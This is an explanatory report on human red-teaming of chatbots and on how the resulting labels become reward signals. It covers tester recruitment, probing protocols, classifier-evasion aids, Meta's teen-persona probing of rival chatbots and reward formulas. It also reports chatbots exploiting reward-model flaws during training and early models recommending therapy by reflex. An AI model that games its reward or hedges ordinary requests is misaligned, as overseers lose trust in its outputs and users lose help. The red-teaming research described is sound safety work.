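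| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's attackers | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the figures | 19 survey respondents | 115 of 324 workers | Study participants |
| Location or nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | All based in the US | All resident in the UK |
| Women | 44% | 52% | 54% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 48% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 81% |
| University degree | 89% | 64% | 100% (required) |

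All three groups were far more educated than the general public. Ganguli and colleagues compared their group with the US census, in which about 33% of people had a degree. Only one of their 115 respondents identified as Hispanic and three as Asian.

These percentages count people, not how much work each person did. About 50 of Anthropic's workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not tell whether those 50 resembled the rest, or whether people from different backgrounds tried different attacks. The InstructGPT figures are also limited because they come from a voluntary survey in which each respondent accounts for about 5% of the total.

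OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* argued that when people might disagree about how a model should behave, the labellers should include members of the groups it will affect. The project's own labellers skewed white and American, according to a survey that 21 of them answered. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, attributes the Western slant in language models' views partly to a lack of annotators from diverse groups. But hiring more widely may not be enough to correct it. Few of InstructGPT's surveyed labellers were American, yet OpenAI had selected its labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers.

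The wider industry looks more like InstructGPT's workforce than Sparrow's. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, told AFP that data labellers are generally between 18 and 30 and mostly live in low-wage countries. His description covers all data labelling, including outlining objects in photographs, so it is only a rough guide to the people who probe chatbots.

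### From generalists to specialists

Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers could judge technical answers, so they suggested bringing in outside organisations with the right expertise. They noted that the team that probed DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, was already made up of specialists chosen for their fields.

Since then, developers have also wanted experts for ordinary training. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on general ratings had learned to sound clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can automatically check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began to pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields.

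Vendors' adverts reflect this demand for specialists. Dawn found Scale AI's Outlier looking for experts in biology, Malay and computer coding in Spanish. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms such as Mercor now offer some professionals $100 an hour or more. *Medical Experts*, a listing on the job board AITraining.jobs, seeks US medical doctors for remote contract work with Turing, another vendor. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 people from the team that trains its chatbot and planned to expand its specialist tutors while cutting back on generalists.

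Specialists improve labels more when a rule depends on facts in their field. In the earlier example of the patient with blood-pressure tablets, the company's rule bans any advice to change a dose, safe or not, so a careful layperson can apply it. A doctor would help more if the rule banned only advice that could injure the patient, because a doctor would know whether taking half a dose until Monday was dangerous.

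Even vendors that advertise expertise still offer generalist work. For her second project at Mercor, Katya rated whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with real users. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

The workforce has also become much larger. InstructGPT had about 40 labellers. In September 2026, Cox reported, citing an internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. They do a variety of work, and Cox does not say how many probe models or label violations.

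Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. It also says that its network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. That means fewer than one in a hundred members work in a given week, so the larger number presumably counts people who have signed up. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese model developers as clients.

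### What developers disclose

Developers now publish system cards, reports that describe a new model and how they tested it. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says it works with data-work platforms whose workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Adversarial testing includes the probing that AI teachers do. Anthropic also says it requires the platforms to pay fairly and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. It does not name the platforms there or say how many people did the work, where they lived or how they were selected. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers had published most of these details about the people who attacked their models.

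In September 2026, Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models, as Cox reported in the article on OpenAI's Project Lily.

Meta published the number of questions and the pass marks for the tests it used to screen Llama 2 annotators. But *Decoding Alignment* found nothing on how many annotators Meta used or who they were, and no related information in Meta's later work on the Llama models.

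## How a probing session is run

A tester who has passed the screening opens a web page, reads an assignment and starts a chat with the model. When the chat ends, the tester gives a verdict. Other people often read and judge the conversation too. The developer stores the transcript with the verdicts. How the developer sets up each step affects which failures the testers find.

Three published protocols differ at nearly every step. Two are from projects already described, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's 2022 study of crowdworkers. The third, Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), gave testers much more detailed assignments and took more care over who judged the results.

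| | Sparrow | Anthropic, 2022 | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One assigned rule | Tester's own choice | One assigned rule, with further conditions |
| Choice between replies | In a separate task | At every turn | None |
| Tester's verdict | Did the model break the rule? (five points) | How successful was the attack? (0 to 4) | Did the model break this rule or any other? |
| Other readers | For some conversations | Three, for a sample of 1,000 | Two for each conversation, sometimes a third |
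| Pay | For time | Mostly per set of five conversations | For time |
| Testers | Number not given | 324 | 225 |
| Conversations | 14,576 | 38,961 | 8,360 |

### The assignment

Glaese and colleagues gave each Sparrow tester a single rule and a note saying they were concerned the model sometimes broke it. They asked testers to pick a topic on which that might happen and then steer "a reasonable conversation" towards a violation. Testers could skip a rule without penalty if they found it upsetting. The researchers also limited how much data they collected on sensitive rules, so the totals are uneven, with 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and 284 for the rule against sexual aggression.

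Anthropic's workers chose their own aim and typed a short description of the planned attack before starting. Ganguli and colleagues asked for this description partly to keep each conversation to one topic. The software connected each worker to one of several models at random, without revealing which.

In STAR, software wrote each assignment by filling in a template with random values. The assignment named a rule from the company's safety policy, a use for the model, such as entertainment or looking up information, and a low, medium or high level of adversariality, meaning how hard the tester should push. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also named a group by race, gender or both. The tester had to choose a topic before the chat began. For example, a tester assigned to use the model for entertainment and draw out a stereotype about Asian women with only mild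 pressure might choose to talk about films.

Because the values were random, the researchers could later work out which of them made failures more likely. They found that the model was no more likely to fail on one race than another, or on one gender than another. But when they looked at race and gender together, the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. A project that lets testers choose their own targets would probably not collect enough conversations about each group to detect this.

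Detailed assignments also have drawbacks. Each combination of labels needs enough conversations for a reliable estimate, so five labels for race and three for gender would require enough for fifteen groups. Testers can keep only a limited number of conditions in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues used at most five. They warned that such constraints may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggested giving specialists the generated assignment only as a starting point.

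### The conversation and the choice of replies

Anthropic asked for four turns, and most conversations ended within that. STAR encouraged its testers to continue for 10 to 15 turns but let them decide when to stop, and they averaged about 16. Even if that count includes the model's messages, STAR's conversations were about twice as long as Anthropic's. With more turns, a tester can establish a story before asking for anything the policy forbids, like the patient in the earlier example who brought in her neighbour only at the end.

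Anthropic's workers saw two replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. If 10% of replies to a message are harmful, a worker who sees two independent replies has a 19% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

The conversation continues from the worse reply each time, whereas an ordinary user gets whichever reply the model produces. The share of successful attacks therefore probably overstates how often the same messages would work outside the study. The worker's choice also doesn't show whether either reply was bad, because a worker who gets two polite refusals still has to mark one of them as more harmful.

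Sparrow's developers collected preference labels in a separate task. Raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several ways to continue it. The model wrote the user's lines as well as its own. Separating the tasks let testers concentrate on their rule, but it also meant that many of these raters had never probed the model or judged a conversation against the rules. Glaese and colleagues thought these raters might have unknowingly picked replies that broke a rule.

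### The verdict

Sparrow's testers chose from five ratings: "definitely break", "probably break", "unsure", "probably follow" and "definitely follow". For training, the researchers merged the two "break" ratings into one label and the two "follow" ratings into another.

Anthropic's workers rated how successful they had been at making the model say something bad, from 0 for not successful to 4 for very successful. Most ratings fell near the two ends of the scale, with more at 0, and the workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. This question is less precise than Sparrow's, because a worker who wanted dangerous instructions and got only a rude remark could reasonably answer 1 or 3.

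Testers know what they were trying to do, which helps them spot subtle violations, and using their verdicts saves paying another reader. But they are also judging their own work, and after ten minutes of trying, they may be inclined to count a borderline reply as a success. STAR's testers also gave an initial verdict, but the protocol relied on other people for the main ratings.

### Second readers and arbitration

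Two people read each STAR conversation and rated whether the model had broken the assigned rule. They used a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", with no "unsure" option, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then gave another rating with an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings.

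This threshold catches confident disagreements but misses some doubtful ones. "Probably broken" and "probably not broken" are opposite verdicts only one step apart on the scale, so two readers who split that way would not trigger arbitration.

The written reasons showed that readers disagreed over whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule. They also disagreed about conversations in which the model refused at first and complied later, because some thought the tester was to blame for forcing or tricking it. The developer needs to rule on both questions.

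STAR also matched readers to the subject. Medical professionals judged conversations about medical rules, fact-checkers judged those about public discourse, and members of the targeted group normally judged those about hate speech and stereotypes. To measure the effect, the researchers gave some of the hate speech and stereotype conversations to people outside the group. Members of the group judged the rule broken in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper reports 30% in one place and 39% in another, and the higher figure fits better with its separate results for the two rules. On hate speech, the figures were 50% for members and 41% for outsiders. On stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance.

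Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model merely failed to challenge something offensive the tester had said. The figures can't show which readers were right, but Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark is aimed at have relevant experience and a stronger claim to judge it.

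The researchers also tried matching testers to the targeted group, on the theory that people know the stereotypes about their own group best and would attack more realistically. Members of the group carried out half of these attacks and outsiders carried out the rest, but their success rates did not differ significantly. On this evidence, a developer with a limited number of people from a given group should use them as readers before using them as testers.

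In Anthropic's study, three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks, half on a model trained with RLHF and half on one trained without it. They rated each attack's success on the scale the original worker had used and tagged it with up to two of 20 topics. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues used second readings to find harms missing from their rules. They picked 31 conversations that the tester considered harmful in general but in which the two later readers had not both found a specific harm rule broken. They added five that both later readers, but not the tester, considered harmful in general. They could then concentrate their search for new harms on 36 conversations instead of all 566.

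### What goes into the record

A full record of each session is much more useful to a developer than the verdict alone. Anthropic's records included the worker's plan and self-rating, the transcript, and the model's type and size. Ganguli and colleagues also had a reward model score each of the model's replies for harmfulness, and used the worst score as a second measure of the attack's success. This measure broadly but not perfectly agreed with the workers' ratings.

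Nearly half the attacks, 17,739, targeted a single model because the researchers wanted its paired replies as training data. Any comparison of models based on this collection has to account for that imbalance.

Before publishing the data for others to study, Anthropic checked it for personal information. The researchers found 916 attacks that tried to get the model to reveal such information. Some of the addresses in the replies were invented. Identity numbers were harder to check, so the researchers used a pattern-matching program to find possible personal data and filtered it out.

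A full transcript also helps when the policy changes, because the developer can have people judge the old conversation against the new rule without paying someone to probe the model again. If STAR's assignment and written reasons are attached, those people can see what the tester was asked to do and why earlier readers disagreed.

### Software that helps the tester

As a model improves, testers need longer to find each failure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much software could speed testers up (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). They tested a system simpler than a chatbot, in which one model continued short stories and a classifier was supposed to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. Contractors wrote passages in which someone got hurt but which the classifier scored as almost certainly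 harmless.

In the first round, contractors worked by trial and error on a page that displayed the classifier's score. The researchers then changed the page to highlight the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the page also listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor could accept a suggestion or rewrite the passage freely, but the passage still had to describe an injury.

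Contractors took 20 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier without the aids and 13 minutes with them. The researchers then tested a classifier trained on failures from all the earlier rounds. Contractors needed an average of 44 minutes to find a failure in it without the aids and 26 with them. The 44-minute figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but the aids clearly helped against both classifiers. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the aids.

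Time per failure is a useful measure because, when failures are rare, two models may both have violation rates close to zero even if one is much harder to break. In their main comparison of classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day so that all the classifiers got about the same amount of effort. They did not tell contractors which classifier they had.

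A tester's belief that an attack has worked needs checking. Contractors were supposed to submit a passage only if they thought it described an injury, but labellers marked just 46% of the training passages from the first round as injurious, and 62% of the passages written with the aids. In the final comparison, two other contractors checked each passage, and a third decided when they disagreed.

These aids would be harder to build for a chatbot. The classifier gave every passage a single score, and the software could calculate how each word affected it. A chatbot produces a new reply to each message, and a small change of wording can change the rest of the conversation. A reward model could supply a score, but testers would then look for replies with low scores and might miss violations that the reward model fails to detect.

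### How pay shapes the attacks

If a developer paid a bonus for each violation and let testers choose their targets, most testers would choose the rules that were easiest to break. In the ratings used to train Sparrow's rule reward model, people judged that the model had broken the rule on feelings and opinions 41% of the time, and the rule on legal advice 8% of the time. At £1 per violation, a hundred conversations would earn about £41 on the first rule and £8 on the second. Once testers had found an approach that worked on the first rule, they would use it again, so the developer would pay for many examples of the same failure and learn very little about legal advice.

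None of the three projects paid a bonus for successful attacks, so they offer no direct comparison. But Anthropic's study reported low-quality attacks even without such a bonus. It paid workers on Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not the attacks worked. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, and faster workers earned more. Some reused a single request for insults and changed only a couple of words each time. Ganguli and colleagues blamed the incentive to complete as many tasks as possible.

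Sparrow and STAR paid testers for their time and assigned their targets, so testers had no reason to rush or look for an easy target. A tester who spends an hour failing to get legal advice earns as much as one who quickly gets the model to claim a feeling. However, fixed pay doesn't reward persistence. If a tester gives up after two half-hearted messages, the record looks just like evidence of a safe model unless someone reads the transcript.

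Developers can also make old tricks stop working. Partway through their first round, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the classifier with one they had trained on some of the failures found so far, to get more varied attacks. Weidinger and colleagues mention another approach, from research on classifiers, of adjusting the reward so that people earn more for finding important weaknesses. They note that simply buying more attacks is expensive and may not help, since several people can exploit the same flaw.

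### How varied the attacks are

Weidinger and colleagues also measured the variety of attacks in random samples from STAR, Anthropic's study and an event at DEF CON, a hacker convention. For comparison, they added conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Software grouped the conversations by similarity of content into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. If the conversations had been spread evenly, any three clusters would have held 15% of them.

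| Collection | Share in its three largest clusters | Themes of those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 52% | Help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime |
| DEF CON | 43% | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords |
| STAR | 56% | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine |
| Flagged by users | 55% | Advice and recommendations; software and images; refusals |

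By this measure, STAR's attacks were no more varied than the others. The paper's abstract claims improved coverage, but the counts support a narrower claim that detailed assignments let a developer decide where attacks concentrate. The researchers make this claim too. STAR's largest clusters matched its instructions. Anthropic and DEF CON gave testers more freedom, and their attacks also clustered, but in areas that nobody had chosen as the main targets.

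Within its target area, STAR spread attacks fairly evenly across races and genders. The exceptions were non-binary people and Asian and Hispanic men, because the researchers could not recruit enough of them.

The flagged conversations were quite different from all three collections of attacks. About 30% of them were about advice and recommendations, a cluster that held only about 1% of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of the other two collections. Another 13% were about software or images, and STAR had none of these. Some of the difference is harmless, because users also flag answers that are merely useless, and STAR's testers could not upload documents. The clusters may also reflect each model's style as well as the subject. Even so, a developer that relied only on these attacks would have seen little of what real users complained about.

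### Contractors posing as teenagers

To test rules that apply only to certain users, a tester has to appear to be one of those users. In 2026 WIRED reported on Cannes, a Meta project in which hundreds of contractors pretended to be under 18. According to The Next Web's summary of WIRED's findings, *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, the contractors created accounts with false birth dates on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. They sent prompts and images, then copied the replies into spreadsheets. The contracting firm Covalen ran the project, which was still active in April 2026.

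One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. Many were written as if by a child in crisis. The images included pills and knives. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026) ("Those ChatGPT blunders turn out to be the work of Meta's contractors") reports that testers also wrote in French and Spanish. STAR tested its model only in English.

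A persona like this can reveal problems that an adult's account would miss, since a chatbot may treat users differently depending on their stated age. It is less clear how well adults imitate teenagers. STAR could recruit people from the groups it studied, but a company can't reasonably hire 13-year-olds to talk to chatbots about self-harm.

Meta did not deny the work. It told WIRED that "testing and benchmarking chatbot responses" was responsible, standard practice in the industry, and that it did not use benchmarks of competitors to train its own models. One former contractor suspected that it did, but The Next Web reports no evidence of this. If Meta's account is right, Cannes used probing to measure how rival chatbots handled these subjects, and the results did not directly change any model.

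The three other companies had not agreed to the tests, and their terms of service prohibit this kind of testing. Google said it had not approved the project and did not know its purpose, and Character.AI called it a violation of its terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the prompts for WIRED. She said a long project using fake children's accounts was not what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation, and described it as a "governance gray zone" in which safety could serve as a cover for anticompetitive practices.

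## Turning labels into a reward

A probing session gives the developer a transcript and a judgment of whether the chatbot broke a rule, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every reply. Reward models supply the scores, and how developers combine these scores determines whether a reply's helpfulness can offset a rule violation.

### Scores from preference labels

A preference label records only that someone chose one reply over another. To turn many such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. It gives each reply a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

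P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the conversation so far, A and B are two possible replies, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for reply A. P is a probability, and exp(−z) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −z. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula predicts that people will choose A 69% of the time.

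The reward model has to learn scores that fit the labels. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The logarithm is the natural one. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. The program adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

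Developers vary this in small ways. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine replies at a time, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and trained on all of them. Meta's annotators also rated how much better the chosen reply was. *Llama 2* describes subtracting a margin from the score gap before applying σ for its helpfulness and safety models, with a larger margin for clearer preferences. With a margin of 1, A's lead of 0.8 would become a deficit of 0.2 and the loss would rise from 0.37 to 0.80, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong.

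The basic formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so no particular score separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. A comparison between two dreadful replies also still produces a winner. Glaese and colleagues partly corrected this for Sparrow by letting raters mark every option as bad. In training, they treated that label as a win for an imaginary reply with a score of 0. They also added a random reply from another conversation to each comparison, which taught the reward model to give off-topic answers low scores.

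### The penalty for drifting

Once the reward model is ready, the training program adjusts the chatbot to increase this quantity:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over conversations x from the training set and over the replies y that the chatbot writes to them. The symbol π stands for the chatbot in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives reply y in conversation x. The starting model, π₀, stays frozen. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from that model:

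KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

This average again runs over the chatbot's own replies. The number β sets how heavily drifting counts against the reward.

Suppose the chatbot has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain reply. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with Sparrow's β of 0.2 the penalty for that reply is about 0.46. With the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, it is about 0.002. Meta set β for Llama 2 at 0.01 for two smaller models and 0.005 for two larger ones. The projects scaled their rewards differently, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty had little effect for most of training and might have been unnecessary.

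The penalty helps stop a chatbot from finding replies that score well without being good. Bai and colleagues checked for such replies by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained chatbots against the first reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second fell behind the first, which suggests the chatbots were exploiting flaws in the first reward model.

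The same researchers wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the preference score directly as the reward, and that they had done so for simplicity and because earlier work did. They expected that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve a model's worst replies. A preference score rewards an improvement from terrible to bad as much as an equal step from good to excellent, but a developer with a behaviour policy usually cares more about the first.

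### Sparrow's rule model

Rule labels provide the fixed line that preference scores lack. Sparrow's rule model reads a conversation, the text of one rule and a question asking whether Sparrow followed it. The model is itself a language model, so it assigns probabilities to the answers "Yes" and "No". The probability of "Yes" is written here as q, and 1 − q is the estimated probability that Sparrow broke the rule at some point in the conversation. The loss takes two forms:

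loss = −log q, if the rater said that Sparrow followed the rule

loss = −log(1 − q), if the rater said that Sparrow broke it

An estimate of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 when the rater found no violation and 2.30 when the rater found one. Because the rule is part of the text the model reads, one model can handle all 23 rules. The software processes the conversation once and reuses that work for each rule, so checking more rules adds little computation.

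The training data came mainly from Sparrow's 14,576 probing conversations, each rated on one or more rules. Glaese and colleagues also used ratings of ordinary conversations. The published counts for each rule add up to 27,522 ratings. The researchers trained on 70% of the conversations and kept the rest for testing.

The loss accepts only two labels, so the researchers used the merged "break" and "follow" labels and discarded "unsure". A rater who thought a reply probably broke the rule therefore had the same influence as one who was certain. The researchers could have kept some information about raters' certainty by training towards intermediate values, such as 0.5 for "unsure".

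The rule model can still learn uncertainty from disagreement between raters. If seven of ten raters say that Sparrow followed a rule in very similar conversations, the average loss is lowest when q is 0.7. The model can also learn the raters' shared mistakes.

### Probing conversations as starting points

The second use of probing conversations, as starting points for reinforcement learning, doesn't depend on the tester's verdict. Each of Sparrow's training episodes consisted of a single message that continued an earlier conversation, and the reward models scored that message once it was complete. Even a conversation that a tester had marked "unsure" could therefore be used.

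These openings matter because a penalty for breaking rules has no effect if the chatbot never comes close to breaking one. If every reply to a question about astronauts gets a rule score near 1, the score gives no basis for favoring one reply over another during training. A half-finished probing conversation, like the earlier one about blood-pressure tablets, leads to both compliant and non-compliant replies, so their scores differ.

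Glaese and colleagues mixed in three other kinds of opening:

- They took questions from an existing dataset.
- They had a language model write provocative questions, prompting it with adjectives such as "medical" and "legal".
- They let Sparrow continue its own conversations by writing both sides, up to 12 messages. A message joined the pool only if it had the right format and a high enough reward.

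Bai and colleagues also reused their workers' conversations in this way, combining 137,000 openings from them with 369,000 written by a language model. They found that both kinds trained the chatbot with about the same efficiency. A developer could therefore supplement a limited supply of human openings with generated ones, though their language model imitated about ten good human examples at a time.

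### One reward model for both aims

Bai and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness in the simplest way, by training one reward model on both kinds of comparison. Their main dataset had about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. In the harmlessness sessions, workers marked the more harmful reply, and the other reply counted as the winner. The reward model gave each reply a single score, and the chatbot's reward was that score minus the penalty for drifting.

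The balance between the two aims depends on the mix of comparisons and on the mix of conversations used in reinforcement learning, rather than on a formula. Some early versions of the chatbot recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. With no separate safety score to give less weight, the researchers partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

The labels also limited what a model could learn from the single score. Workers picked the more harmful of two replies and continued the conversation from it. Their choices showed the reward model what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. Models could therefore learn to refuse flatly more easily than they could learn to give a better answer. Bai and colleagues planned to have workers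 choose the best reply in future.

### Sparrow's product and the diluted violation

Sparrow kept its preference and rule scores separate and combined them in two different ways. One was reranking, which happens when the chatbot answers a user and involves no further training. Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, and the software showed the user the one with the highest combined score:

R = σ(p − m) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

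Here p is the candidate reply's preference score and m is the average preference score on a set of test data, so the first factor is the estimated chance that a person would prefer this reply to an average one. q₁ to qₙ are the estimated probabilities that the reply follows each of the n rules. Raising their product to the power 1/n gives their geometric mean.

Suppose a user asks what to do with £5,000 in savings. Reply A confidently tells her where to invest it, and reply B explains the general options. A's preference score is 1.2 and B's is 0.4, where the average is 0. The rule model estimates the probability that each reply follows three rules: 0.95 for both on staying on topic, 0.20 for A and 0.90 for B on financial advice, and 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B on assumptions about the user.

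The product of the three probabilities is 0.171 for A and 0.812 for B, and the cube roots are about 0.56 and 0.93. B scores higher overall, 0.56 to 0.43, so the user sees the reply that follows the rules.

Now suppose the rule model checks all 23 of Sparrow's rules. Reply A still scores 0.20 on the financial advice rule, and every other score for both replies is 1.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
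| Preference factor | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Rule factor, 3 rules | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Combined score, 3 rules | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Rule factor, 23 rules | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Combined score, 23 rules | 0.72 | 0.60 |

A now wins easily. It is just as likely to break the financial rule as before, but the formula averages its score on that rule with its scores on 22 unrelated rules. If all the other scores are 1, A wins only when there are seven or more rules. Even if A's probability of compliance fell from 0.20 to 0.01, B would still lose by 0.60 to 0.63. The software would choose B only if the rule model put A's chance of following the rule below about 0.3%.

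The root causes this dilution. Without it, A would score 0.15 and lose badly. But a plain product lets small doubts accumulate, so a harmless reply with a probability of 0.97 on each of 23 rules would lose half its score. The developers could instead use only the lowest rule score, which again gives A 0.15 and hardly affects the harmless reply. But a single false alarm from the rule model would then be enough to reject a good answer.

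The example is a deliberately difficult case for the formula. Real rule scores are rarely exactly 1, and another of the eight candidates might be as attractive as A without breaking a rule. The danger is greatest when people like the violation itself, as they might with confident financial advice.

### Whether Sparrow's training reward has the same problem

For training, Glaese and colleagues used a sum instead of a product:

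R = p′ + (q₁′ + q₂′ + … + qₙ′) / n − bT − cF

A prime means that the software has normalised a score, by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its recent standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. T is the length of the reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and b is a small penalty per token. F is 1 if the reply has the wrong format and 0 otherwise, and c is a large penalty. (Sparrow's replies got scores from two preference models in training. The formula writes them as one term.)

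The sum also divides the rule scores by n, so a single violation can again have little effect on it. The size of the effect depends on whether the scores are normalised before or after averaging, which the paper describes in two ways. The formula in its appendix normalises each rule score and then takes the average, but the main text reads as if the software averages the scores first and normalises the result.

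A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose preference scores have a standard deviation of 1, so A keeps its lead of 0.8. Suppose also that, for each of the 23 rules, 5% of replies score 0.20 and the rest score 1, and that violations of different rules are unrelated. Each rule score then has a standard deviation of about 0.17.

If the software normalises first, A's shortfall of 0.8 on the financial rule becomes about 4.6 standard deviations. Dividing that by 23 gives a penalty of 0.20, and A wins by 0.60.

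If it averages the scores first, the shortfall shrinks to 0.035. But the average of 23 unrelated scores also varies much less than any single score, with a standard deviation of about 0.036, so normalising brings the penalty back up to 0.96, and B wins by 0.16.

The appendix formula shares the dilution problem, while the other version reduces it. In this calculation, the appendix formula divides the effect of one violation by 23, and the other version divides it by the square root of 23, about 4.8. The other version would reduce dilution less if violations tended to occur together, because the average would then vary more. Normalising also increases the penalty for rare violations. If only 1% of replies broke each rule, the penalty under the appendix formula would rise to 0.44, though A would still get the higher reward.

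A small penalty can change a chatbot over thousands of updates, provided the preference score doesn't reward the behavior being penalized. Adding rule scores reduced Sparrow's violations overall, but not for some rules, including those on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that the causes were persuasive search results, too little data, and preference raters who unknowingly chose replies that broke rules. Diluting the rule scores could have made this last problem worse, but the team did not test other ways of combining the scores.

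### Llama 2's switch

Meta avoided adding safety to helpfulness. It trained a separate reward model for each and used only one of the two scores for any given reply:

R = S, if the prompt has a safety tag or S is below 0.15

R = H, otherwise

Each reply had a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe replies. The software chose one of the two scores, R, converted it with the formula log(R / (1 − R)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and normalised the result.

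On an untagged prompt, a reply with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.10 gets a reward of 0.10. A higher helpfulness score would not raise that reward. If the safety score were 0.20, the same reply would get 0.9.

The threshold of 0.15 was low enough to limit false alarms. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the replies that scored below it were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe replies scored that low. The remaining 45% would have earned their full helpfulness score if their prompts had no tag. The tags therefore mattered a lot, because the safety score always applied to tagged prompts.

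Tagged prompts had the opposite weakness because their reward left out the helpfulness model's score. A flat refusal could therefore score as well as a careful, safe answer unless the safety model rated the answer higher. Meta mixed 10% helpfulness comparisons into the safety model's training data, which it found especially useful for pairs in which both replies were safe.

Meta's results only partly support using separate models for helpfulness and safety. On the helpfulness test, the helpfulness model picked the reply that people preferred in 63.2% of pairs, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. On the safety test, the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The helpfulness model had also trained on some safety comparisons, so it is a rough stand-in for a joint model, and the difference suggests that specialising in safety brought a small gain. The gain was larger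 on safety pairs in which annotators found one reply significantly better, where the safety model scored 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

### Safe RLHF's adjustable penalty

A fixed threshold or weight has to suit the chatbot at every stage of training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a penalty that changes as the chatbot does. Annotators first marked each reply as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness, so annotators don't have to decide which aim matters more.

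The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, whose score is r. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, whose score C is higher for more harmful replies. The cost model's loss has an extra term for each reply:

−log σ(s × C), where s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one

This term makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless replies, which comparisons alone could not do. Training pushes the cost of harmful replies above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

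The aim is then to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost within a limit:

maximise the average of r, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

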